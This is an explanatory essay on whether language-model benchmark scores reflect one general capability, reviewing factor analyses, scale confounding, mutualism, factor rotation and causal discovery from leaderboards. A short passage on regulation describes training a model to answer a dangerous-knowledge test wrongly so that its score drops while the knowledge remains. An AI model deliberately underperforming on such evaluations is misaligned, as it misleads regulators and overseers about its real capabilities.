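In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the structure that psychologists find in people's test scores. They downloaded results for 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. The average correlation between scores on different tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

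The planned model, with four abilities under a general factor, failed because it gave two of the abilities negative residual variances, which are impossible. Models with one factor and two factors both fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac then tried a model in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the reading and knowledge tests also load on a second one. They allowed the errors of three pairs of tests to correlate, adding the third pair based on the software's diagnostics. This model fitted acceptably by most measures. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

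Ilić and Gignac settled on the statistical model behind the 65.6% figure after seeing others fail on the same data, so the figure is a product of that search. The strong correlations are much less open to this doubt because they don't depend on a fitted model. But Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests were narrower than a human intelligence battery, with no spatial tasks, for instance, which may have inflated the general factor. They also found that language models' scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters.

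The figures of 33%, 80% and 65.6% are not directly comparable. Burnell and colleagues' figure is a share of the shared variance, while the other two are shares of the total variance, and Ruan and colleagues' figure comes from components with no error term. The tests also differ. *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes the disagreement over whether there are three factors or one to test collections that do not cover the relevant range of abilities.

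A later analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), again found a single factor, using data from 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The paper treats this both as evidence of a general capability and as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. A more varied set of benchmarks could help distinguish these explanations, because the factor should weaken if the original benchmarks were simply too alike but persist if the models have one general ability.

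### Does the general factor measure size?

Kearns suspected that the dominant factors in these studies were stand-ins for scale. People differ in no comparable way, so psychologists' models have no place for a number like the parameter count. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

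score = loadings × capabilities + error

Placing size upstream of capability is an assumption about causes, which the fit alone does not test.

The 4,395 models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The 19 subtasks, all multiple choice, came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when its creators chose them. In one subtask, the model must identify the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce, and in another it must detect sarcasm.

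Model size alone accounted for 52% of the variance in scores on a task about humorous names, but only 12% on the puzzle about liars. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So size explains some of the tendency of scores to rise together but leaves much of it unexplained.

Kearns then fitted five-factor models that differed in whether they included size and whether they used raw or transformed scores. The transformation subtracts the score expected from guessing and stretches the scale near the top, so that straight lines can replace S-shaped curves. On a task with two options, for example, going from 95% to 99% counts for about five times as much as going from 75% to 79%.

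| Scores used | Size included? | Error of fit (RMSEA, 0 is best) | Largest factors, as shares of the shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | Not given |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns compares the first row with the last. The ordinary factor model has one dominant factor, which has the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The structured capabilities model has two large factors and a smaller one. Kearns concludes that including size shows that the general factor is an illusion, and that Ilić and Gignac's general ability is best explained as a proxy for scale.

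The third row undermines this conclusion. When the scores are transformed but size is left out, the factors divide in almost exactly the same way. The transformation alone was enough to break up the dominant factor, so Kearns cannot attribute the division to size. The second row, where only size changes, would be a fairer test, but Kearns does not report the shares for that model.

The new factors also still correlate with size. Size accounts for 47% of the variance in the first model's dominant factor, and for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the structured model's three largest factors. If 47% is enough to make the dominant factor a proxy for scale, then the second new factor, at 55%, is a better proxy than the factor it was meant to replace.

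The versions without size have better absolute fit, with an RMSEA of 0.062 for the transformed scores, compared with 0.068 when size is included. The versions with size do better on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which improve when a model makes the data more probable and worsen with each extra parameter. Size carries information about the scores, so including it makes them easier to predict. But the structured model also has to reproduce the correlation between size and each of the 19 tasks, and it can do so only through the five factors. The poorer absolute fit suggests that size affects some tasks in ways those factors don't capture.

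Kearns also tested prediction, leaving out one subtask at a time. Kearns used the bottom 80% of scores on that subtask to estimate how it depends on the capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model was better than the components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference comes from a single subtask, in which the language model works out when somebody could have been at a certain place.

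Kearns interprets the three main factors as capabilities that emerge at different model sizes. The first loads most strongly on simple counting and on reading tables and formulas, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on keeping track of several steps, which is mostly limited to the largest models. This interpretation is plausible, but Kearns arrived at it after fitting the factors and has not yet run the confirmatory analysis that could contradict it.

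The model is purely observational, so Kearns describes capabilities as "causing" scores only in scare quotes, which "must stay in place". Kearns suggests that future studies could intervene on the neural circuits linked to capabilities.

### Separating abilities question by question

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies a multidimensional form of item response theory, in which a question can depend on several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Developers normally use six of these benchmarks to measure general reasoning and ten to measure safety. The method did not use this grouping, but each time Ai2 ran the analysis, it recovered two main dimensions that match the two groups fairly well.

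One exception is BBQ, a social bias test that also loaded on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor. It correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension but only −0.06 with the safety dimension. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it without relying on a stereotype about age, a language model has to keep track of who did what. A low score on BBQ may therefore come from poor reasoning rather than prejudice.

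WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Ai2 gives language models higher scores on it for not supplying the knowledge. A weak model can therefore get a good safety score because it lacks the knowledge, not because it has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

Ai2 also tested BenchMIRT on answers withheld from the fit, and it predicted 79% of them correctly. A simpler method, which assumes that a language model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, predicted 70% correctly. This difference shows that the question-level estimates contain real information. However, the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by how well they would do on randomly withheld questions.

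The two dimensions also reflect Ai2's choice of benchmarks. A set of reasoning and safety tests is likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and Ai2 says a different mix could produce others. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### An index for frontier models

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers the newest models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it as item response theory applied to whole benchmarks:

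expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a language model has to gain about 35 index points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its own difficulty but worse at separating the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index when it came out in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The equation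 predicts that a model at 174 will score more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark can no longer separate the leading models.

The index can be used to compare models that never took the same tests, but it does not show that they have a single general capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explicitly assumes that each model has one capability number, which it compares to a chess player's Elo rating. The probabilities that Epoch AI now publishes, such as a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, depend on the same assumption. They express uncertainty about where two models stand on one scale, but not about whether one scale is enough to describe their capabilities.

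There are signs that a single ability score isn't quite enough. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier calculation of the Epoch Capabilities Index by domain. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post that adds human results to the data, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for language models. No single order of difficulty can fit both people and models, so the post gives each test-taker four abilities.

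A high position on the index also does not reliably show that a model can do other work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind an earlier version of the index to see how much one dimension leaves out. The first component captured about half the variance, and its largest benchmark weights were all positive. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. Models with high values on it tended to do well on agentic tasks, in which a model acts on a computer over many steps, and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values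 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the post calls the component "Claudiness".

The post then considers two explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved individually, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Scores would then rise together without a general capability causing them.

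The post acknowledges that benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. It counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. A better test would be whether scores on a task unlike anything in the training data still follow the general component. But people outside the companies do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot easily identify such a task.

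## Why does a good statistical fit not show causation?

A factor model can reproduce a table of benchmark scores almost perfectly even if its factors didn't produce those scores. Two imaginary worlds, simplified from the "deep" and "contingent" worlds that Epoch AI describes, show how this can happen. In each, researchers have the scores of thousands of language models on three benchmarks, which test mathematics, history and coding.

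In world A, every model has one general capability, C, which drives all three scores:

score = 0.8 × C + 0.6 × noise

In world B, there is no general capability. Each model has three separate skills, and each skill sets the score on one benchmark. The skills rise together only because larger models have more of all three:

skill = 0.8 × scale + 0.6 × noise

score = skill

C, scale and the noise each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is independent across benchmarks.

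### The same correlations from different causes

Any two benchmark scores have only C in common in world A and only scale in common in world B, so in both worlds they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the noise also follows the same bell curve in both worlds, the entire distribution of scores is the same, and an analyst could not tell from the scores which world they came from. Testing more models would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.64.

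In both worlds, factor analysis finds a single factor with loadings of 0.8, and the one-factor model fits equally well. The factor is C in world A and scale in world B. An analyst in world B who calls it "general ability" has found a real common cause but mislabeled it.

Borsboom and colleagues point out that a latent variable model will fit whenever the scores show the right pattern, and many different processes can produce that pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor across ten benchmarks and calls this "strong evidence" of a general capability. It is strong evidence that the scores are related. But a finding favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and a single strong factor is just as likely in world B as in world A.

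The worlds differ in what happens when somebody intervenes. Suppose that in world A, each extra unit of scale adds one unit of C.

| Intervention | World A (one capability) | World B (three skills) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise scale by 1 | All three scores rise by 0.8 | All three scores rise by 0.8 |
| Lower C by 1 | All three scores fall by 0.8 | Not possible, because there is no C |
| Lower the mathematics skill by 1 | Not possible, because there is no separate skill | The mathematics score falls by 1 and the others stay the same |

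Suppose a company trains a larger version of its model and every score goes up. This is a real intervention, and it shows that scale affects the scores, but not whether it does so through one capability or three skills. To find that out, someone would have to change the proposed capability or skills directly.

### Other reasons why scores rise together

Besides scale, the shared influence in world B could be a shared base model. Many models on a leaderboard come from the same pretrained model, which different developers have trained further. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures. Suppose 50 models come from one base model and 50 from another. If the first base model is better at both mathematics and history, the two scores will correlate strongly across the 100 models. But this correlation comes from comparing only two base models, and there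 is an even chance that one of them is better at both subjects by luck alone. Removing near-duplicates, as Ilić and Gignac did, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because two models can share a base without having nearly the same scores.

Even models from unrelated companies are not independent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that companies train on overlapping collections of internet text, design each model to improve on earlier ones, and optimise for benchmarks they know about. Optimising for a single benchmark raises only that score, which weakens its correlation with the others, but a developer who optimises for one benchmark probably optimises for all the well-known ones. Scores will then rise together in proportion to how much each developer optimised, even if optimising for one test does not improve performance on another. Leaked test questions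 can have the same effect if a large collection of web pages contains the answers to many benchmarks.

Selective release can make unrelated skills look correlated. If the three skills are unrelated but a developer releases a new model only when it beats the last one on every benchmark, the scores of released models will rise together. Other release rules lower the correlations. If developers release any model whose average score is high enough, a released model that is weak at history has to be strong at something else. Every submitted model's results on the OpenLLM Leaderboard are public and permanent, which Kearns notes discourages selective reporting, but developers still choose which models to submit.

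These explanations all involve something outside the model that affects several skills. Two older ideas from psychology concern how the skills themselves are built.

### Overlapping processes

Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor of human intelligence, thought it left a recognisable pattern in the correlations between mental tests. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, the corresponding entries in any two columns of the correlation table have a constant ratio. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce nearly the same pattern without a general factor.

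Each die represented one factor, such as visual memory, and an imaginary boy's score on a test was the total of the dice that counted towards it. Thomson used 145 dice and ten tests. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 each counted towards between two and five tests, so no die came close to being a general factor. Two tests correlate because some dice count towards both:

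correlation = shared dice / √(dice in first test × dice in second test)

For example, one test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they had five in common, which gives an expected correlation of 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson threw the full set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor, averaged 1.04.

Thomson also worked out the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor, 19 dice that counted towards all of them. The two tables of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson calculated that testing even a thousand boys would not be enough to tell them apart. But Thomson warned against concluding that general ability does not exist, because the experiment showed only that Spearman's calculations could not establish it.

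Language models may also use overlapping processes. To answer a benchmark question, a model may have to interpret the instructions, recall facts, keep track of intermediate results and write its answer in the right format. If the mathematics, history and coding benchmarks each depend on 25 equally important processes, and every pair has 16 in common, the scores correlate at 16/25 = 0.64, just as in worlds A and B. With this much overlap, all three benchmarks must share at least 16 + 16 − 25 = 7 processes, but these could be ordinary ones, such as reading the question. Lowering one process by a standard deviation would lower one, two or all three scores by 0.2 standard deviations, depending on which benchmarks use it.

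*Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fits a modern version of Thomson's theory to test data and concludes that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson's theory only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. That may be fair if the theories only describe correlations. As causal claims, they differ, because removing Spearman's general factor would lower every score, while removing any one of Thomson's dice would lower at most five.

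Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, report three other objections to Thomson's theory, made by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more than related ones, and brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments where the theory predicts general ones. The last objection is useful because it doesn't depend on correlations between healthy people's scores. Brain damage is a kind of intervention, though an uncontrolled one, and its effects can count against a theory that fits the correlations well.

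### Skills that strengthen one another

Van der Maas and colleagues prefer mutualism, the rival to g mentioned earlier, in which abilities help each other grow. Better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They describe the growth of each ability with an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

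dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is its growth speed, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much it benefits from ability j. The first part makes growth slow down near the limit, and the second part adds the help from other abilities. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew the limit of each ability independently, so there was no general factor, and set every M, the strength with which one ability helps another, to 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. In another simulation, the abilities did not help each other, but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if the limits had a common cause. The results looked almost the same. The two models are statistically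 equivalent in some special cases, including this one, where all the loadings are equal.

In the mutualism simulation, people differ in overall level because some happen to have higher limits on average. One person may do well because of a high limit for memory and another because of a high limit for language, so two people with the same overall level need not have any particular trait in common. With the simulation's values, the equation predicts that raising one ability's limit by 1 raises that ability by about 1.14 and each of the other 15 by about 0.19.

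In a language model, this kind of help would occur during training. If researchers held back a model's reading skill early in training, its mathematics might also end up worse. If they damaged that skill after training, the damage could no longer slow the growth of its mathematics, although the model might still do badly on mathematics problems it could not read. The simulations show that mutualism can produce a general factor, but not that language models' skills develop this way.

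*On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (VanderWeele and Batty, 2020) proves a related result, that factor analysis can find a single factor even when there are two that affect each other. Suppose that at each step of training, a model's mathematics skill becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of its reading skill, and its reading skill changes in the same way. A model that starts with 2 for mathematics and 0 for reading moves to 1.8 and 0.2, then to 1.64 and 0.36. The average remains 1, but the gap shrinks by a fifth at each step and is about 0.2 after ten steps. Eventually one number is enough to describe both skills, so factor analysis finds one factor.

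VanderWeele and Batty show that if either of two factors affects the other, a single factor is enough to account for the scores once the two settle into an equilibrium. Their proof assumes that outside influences on the factors fade over time. If new training data kept improving mathematics alone, two factors could remain visible. But where the assumption is roughly right, researchers cannot tell from data at a single point in time whether there is one factor or two that affect each other. VanderWeele and Batty think that researchers will almost certainly need scores from at least two points in time, and that the methods for analysing them still need work. A leaderboard usually has only one set of scores per model, taken after training. Adding newer models doesn't solve this, because their scores are not later measurements of the same models.

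### Can analysts just adjust for scale?

If scale might be the confounder, we can remove the part of each score that scale predicts and check whether the scores still correlate. This works in world B, where the correlation falls from 0.64 to 0 because the skills had only scale in common.

The same thing happens in world A when C rises exactly in step with scale. Models of the same size then have the same C, so adjusting for size removes all the variation in C. Scale is a confounder in world B, where it makes unrelated skills look related, but in world A it affects the scores through the capability, so adjusting for it removes the effect the analyst was trying to find.

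Some correlation may remain after the adjustment, as it did in Kearns's data, where the average fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This doesn't decide the matter either. Suppose that C in world A depends only partly on scale:

C = 0.7 × scale + 0.71 × other influences

Each score now correlates with scale at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the correlation between two scores after adjusting for scale is

(0.64 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) = 0.48

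This happens to match Kearns's figure. But it is easy to get 0.48 in world B too, by giving the three skills a second shared influence, such as the quality of the training data:

skill = 0.8 × (0.7 × scale + 0.71 × data quality) + 0.6 × noise

The calculation is the same as before, and there is still no general capability. The analyst could also adjust for data quality if someone had measured it, but data quality might also affect scores through a capability.

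Krakauer makes a similar adjustment for release date, which stands in for everything that developers improve over time. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the variance explained by the first principal component from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. General improvement over time therefore explains only part of the correlation. However, models released in the same month can still differ in size, budget and training data, and any of these could explain the remaining correlation.

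### Several sets of factors can fit equally well

When a model has more than one factor, there is a further problem, which analysts call rotation. The correlations determine how well a set of factors fits, but many different sets fit exactly as well. Imagine a leaderboard with several mathematics tests and several history tests. Two tests of the same subject correlate at 0.65, and two tests of different subjects correlate at 0.33. All of these descriptions reproduce those numbers, apart from rounding:

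| Factors | Loadings of mathematics tests | Loadings of history tests |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, and a leaning towards mathematics over history | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.70 and −0.40 |
| Two independent abilities that both help with every test | 0.78 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.78 |
| A mathematics ability and a history ability that correlate at 0.51 | 0.81 and 0 | 0 and 0.81 |

For example, the first description gives 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 for two mathematics tests and 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33 for a mathematics test and a history test. If these factors were causes, the descriptions would imply different effects. Lowering general ability by 1 would lower every score by 0.7. Lowering the mathematics ability in the last description by 1 would lower the mathematics scores by 0.81 and would not change the history score, unless one ability affects the other. Analysts usually choose the rotation that is easiest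 to interpret or decide in advance which loadings should be zero. Either can be sensible, but the correlations do not determine which rotation to choose.

A factor model can fit well and still have the wrong number of factors. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele simulates six measurements of a single variable, each with a loading of 0.9. Three register differences only in the upper half of the variable's range, and the other three only in the lower half. A one-factor model fits these data very poorly and a two-factor model fits well, although only one variable produced them. Benchmarks can behave the same way. An easy benchmark distinguishes among weak models but gives all the strong ones nearly full marks, while a hard benchmark distinguishes among strong models but gives the weak ones almost no marks. An analyst might then find an "easy" factor and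 a "hard" factor and mistake them for two capabilities.

A single factor that fits well can also hide differences between the measurements. VanderWeele's example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular questionnaire with five statements. One factor seems to account for much of the variation in people's answers. In a study of 12,998 older Americans, agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" was associated with a 28% lower risk of dying within four years. Agreement with "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" was associated with a 2% lower risk, which could easily be due to chance. If one underlying satisfaction produced all five answers and was their only link to mortality, each answer should predict mortality in proportion to its loading. A statistical test strongly rejected this (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). VanderWeele concludes that the questionnaire may still be a reasonable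 summary, but that no single variable of this kind underlies it. The evidence against a common cause came from mortality data, which the factor analysis did not include.

### Is prediction enough?

People who analyse leaderboards can reasonably reply that most of this doesn't matter to them, because they want to predict scores and prediction does not require a causal claim. Suppose a model scores 1.5 on the mathematics benchmark. The best prediction of its history score is 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96 in both worlds. This prediction will be right on average, and it takes much less work than running another benchmark.

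The fits by Ruan and colleagues, Kearns, and Ai2 all predicted held-out scores, which a fit to noise alone could not do. So the patterns in leaderboard data are real and useful, whatever their cause.

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul argues that ranking methods requires only a reliable benchmark, whereas a claim about a capability has to hold beyond the benchmark's own kind of question. When Paul compared rankings across 264,761 paraphrased questions, they hardly changed, with an agreement above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. But scores dropped sharply on new tests with a different structure, from 93.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, although the ranking stayed the same. A company could have relied on the old ranking to choose the best available coding model, but would have been wrong to expect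 that model to solve 94% of its problems.

In every successful prediction of held-out scores, the held-out models came from the same population as the rest. Developers had made them in much the same ways, for much the same reasons. The prediction of 0.96 depends on this, because the figure of 0.64 describes how mathematics and history scores vary together among existing models.

### When developers change how they make models

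Suppose a model scores 0 on both mathematics and history, and its developer uses a new training method to raise its mathematics score to 2. The old correlation predicts a history score of 0.64 × 2 = 1.28. In world B, if the method improves only the mathematics skill, the history score stays at 0. In world A, if the method works by raising C, then C must rise by 2.5, which raises the history score to 2. The prediction is wrong in both worlds. It was correct for models that scored 2 in mathematics without the new method, some of them partly because of noise, but this model scored 2 because the developer intervened.

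The relations between real scores seem to change in this way. Krakauer divided models into periods and calculated how much of the variance in four benchmarks the first component explained in each period. It explained 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. If mathematics and general knowledge used to improve together because developers made everything bigger, a method that mainly helps with reasoning could weaken the relation between them.

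The evidence for this change is weak, however. The last period contains only four models, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. By then, scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum, which can distort correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models, the first component still explained 93%, but the large differences between early and late models can hide a change among the newest ones. An analyst who fits one statistical model to a leaderboard's whole history might therefore not notice that it no longer describes the latest releases.

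Schmon draws a stricter conclusion in *Measuring the Ruler*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Schmon argues that researchers can validate a benchmark only for a particular system, not once and for all, because the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different optimisation histories (what their developers trained and tuned them to do).

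Suppose two models both score 90% on GSM8K. One developer trained on general text and never looked at the benchmark. The other generated a million word problems in the style of GSM8K and trained on those. The first score may be good evidence that the model can handle other kinds of arithmetic problems, while the second may show only that the model can handle problems in the style of GSM8K. Researchers who validated GSM8K on models like the first cannot assume that their conclusion applies to the second.

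A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to full marks that it can no longer separate them. Developers usually respond by building a harder test. Schmon argues that saturation is also evidence about whether the scores still mean what they used to, using GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the coding test HumanEval as examples. Models may have reached the top of GSM8K because they became better at mathematics or because developers became better at preparing them for it, and a harder test does not show which.

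Validating a benchmark separately for each model would take far more work and arguably defeat the purpose of benchmarks, which are useful because anyone can run the same cheap test on every new model. In practice, Schmon proposes only that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions needed to carry a conclusion from one system to another. If two models had very similar training, it may be reasonable to assume that a score means the same for both, but a new training method would be a reason to check again.

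### Uses that need more than a correlation

How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. Koyejo observes in *Compass and certificate* that machine-learning researchers and policy researchers often talk past each other about benchmarks. Machine-learning researchers use scores as a compass to see whether a new method is an improvement, while policy researchers want a certificate that a system is fit for a particular setting. A benchmark can be good at guiding progress without being able to provide that certificate.

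Regulation often needs evidence that capabilities cause scores, not just that the two are correlated. Kearns cites Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", as assessed with tools that include benchmarks. A correlation between scores and dangerous abilities may be enough for officials to decide which models to examine first. But once a score has legal consequences, a developer has a reason to change the score itself. Training a model to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge would lower its score without removing the knowledge, and the correlation that justified the threshold would no longer hold for that model.

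Fixed lists of benchmarks also often go out of date faster than governments can update them, according to the EvalEval Coalition's (2026) slides on a study of benchmark saturation. Private and public benchmarks showed similar saturation, so keeping the questions secret did not help much. The coalition considers the worst case to be a saturated benchmark whose validity was already doubtful, because people may believe it has settled whether models have a capability.

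Developers need causal knowledge most directly when they predict the effect of removing a skill. Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and asks whether its coding will suffer. Across existing models, biology and coding scores might correlate at 0.64. If both scores depend on one capability, as in world A, weakening that capability to lower the biology score will lower the coding score by the same amount. In world B, the scores depend on separate skills, so the developer can remove one and keep the other. The leaderboard is the same in both worlds, so the developer would have to remove the knowledge from a copy of the model and test how well the copy can still code.

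## Can stronger assumptions make leaderboard data causal evidence?

Retraining models to test every causal explanation is expensive. Some researchers instead add assumptions about how the scores arose, so that fewer causal explanations fit the leaderboard data. Kearns modeled capabilities as depending on model size but drew no causal conclusions from the fit. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) do draw causal conclusions in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. From the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, they conclude that general problem solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

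Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden variables and the causal relations among them at the same time, usually by comparing data from several settings. In this study, each setting is a base model.

### From scores to arrows

Most models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard were made by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further. Jin and colleagues identified the base model for 3,360 of 4,576 models, mainly from each model's name, architecture and size. They then analysed each base model's descendants separately. Two models that both come from Llama-3-8B share its pretraining, so that pretraining cannot explain why one scores higher.

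They assume that the scores arise in two stages:

capability = weighted sum of earlier capabilities + independent influence

scores = G × capabilities

The independent influence is whatever in the fine-tuning changes that capability directly. G is a table of loadings, assumed to be the same for every base model, but the weights in the first equation can differ between base models.

The analysis has four steps:

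1. Within each group, find the independent influences, using independent component analysis. Engineers use this technique to separate mixed signals, such as two voices that two microphones have both picked up.
2. Compare the influences across groups to see which capability comes first, which second, and so on.
3. Try every possible way of matching up the influences and keep the one that fits best.
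4. Name each capability after the benchmark it matches most closely.

The first step addresses rotation, the problem that many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well. It requires the factors to be independent, which is stricter than requiring them to be uncorrelated. Unless the factors follow bell curves, only one set is fully independent.

The second step gives the arrows their direction. Suppose reading affects mathematics, and an extra point of reading adds 0.3 points of mathematics in models built on base A but 0.6 points in models built on base B. To isolate each capability's own influence, we subtract what it received from the other:

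| | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on reading | reading | reading |
| Influence on mathematics | mathematics − 0.3 × reading | mathematics − 0.6 × reading |

The formula for reading is the same in both groups, but the formula for mathematics differs. If mathematics affected reading, the formula for reading would differ instead. The analyst therefore places reading before mathematics in the causal order.

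Differences between groups of models substitute for experiments here. Nobody has manipulated a capability directly, but switching base models changes how strongly one capability affects another, and the formula that changes is the one for the affected capability. If the effect were 0.3 in both groups, neither formula would change and the data would not favour either causal direction.

Jin and colleagues began with the eight most common base models. Principal component analysis gave similar results for five of them, and the causal model fitted best when they dropped one of the five, leaving two Llama and two Qwen models. For these four, the influences were close to independent, with an error of 0.04 on a scale where 0 is perfect. The first capability matched BIG-Bench Hard and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The second matched IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things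 like format. The third matched MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems.

### What the direction depends on

Each assumption rules out some causal stories, so the arrows could be wrong if any of them fails:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Among models with the same base, nothing else affects several capabilities at once | Developers who add instruction data also tend to add mathematics data |
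| The independent influences do not follow bell curves | They do, so rotation is a problem again |
| A capability produces the same scores whatever the base model | One base model saw some of the test questions in pretraining |
| Capabilities affect each other in one direction only, and in the same order for every base model | Two skills strengthen each other during training |
| The effects differ enough between base models | An effect is equally strong in all of them |
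| Three capabilities, with straight-line effects, are enough | A benchmark also needs a fourth skill, or scores level off near 100% |

The first assumption is doubtful. Jin and colleagues note that the "base model" listed on the leaderboard is usually itself a fine-tuned version of something like Llama-3-8B. So a group can contain several families, each descended from a different fine-tuned model. If one of these ancestors was good at both following instructions and mathematics, its descendants will be too, so ancestry still confounds comparisons within the group.

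The third assumption matters most for the claim that a capability causes a score. Suppose instruction following has no effect on mathematical reasoning, but models lose marks on MATH when they write the answer in the wrong format, and models from one base lose more marks this way than models from another. The formula for the MATH score will then differ between the groups. An analyst who assumes that G is constant will attribute the difference to the capabilities and draw an arrow from instruction following to mathematical reasoning, even though instruction following affects only the score.

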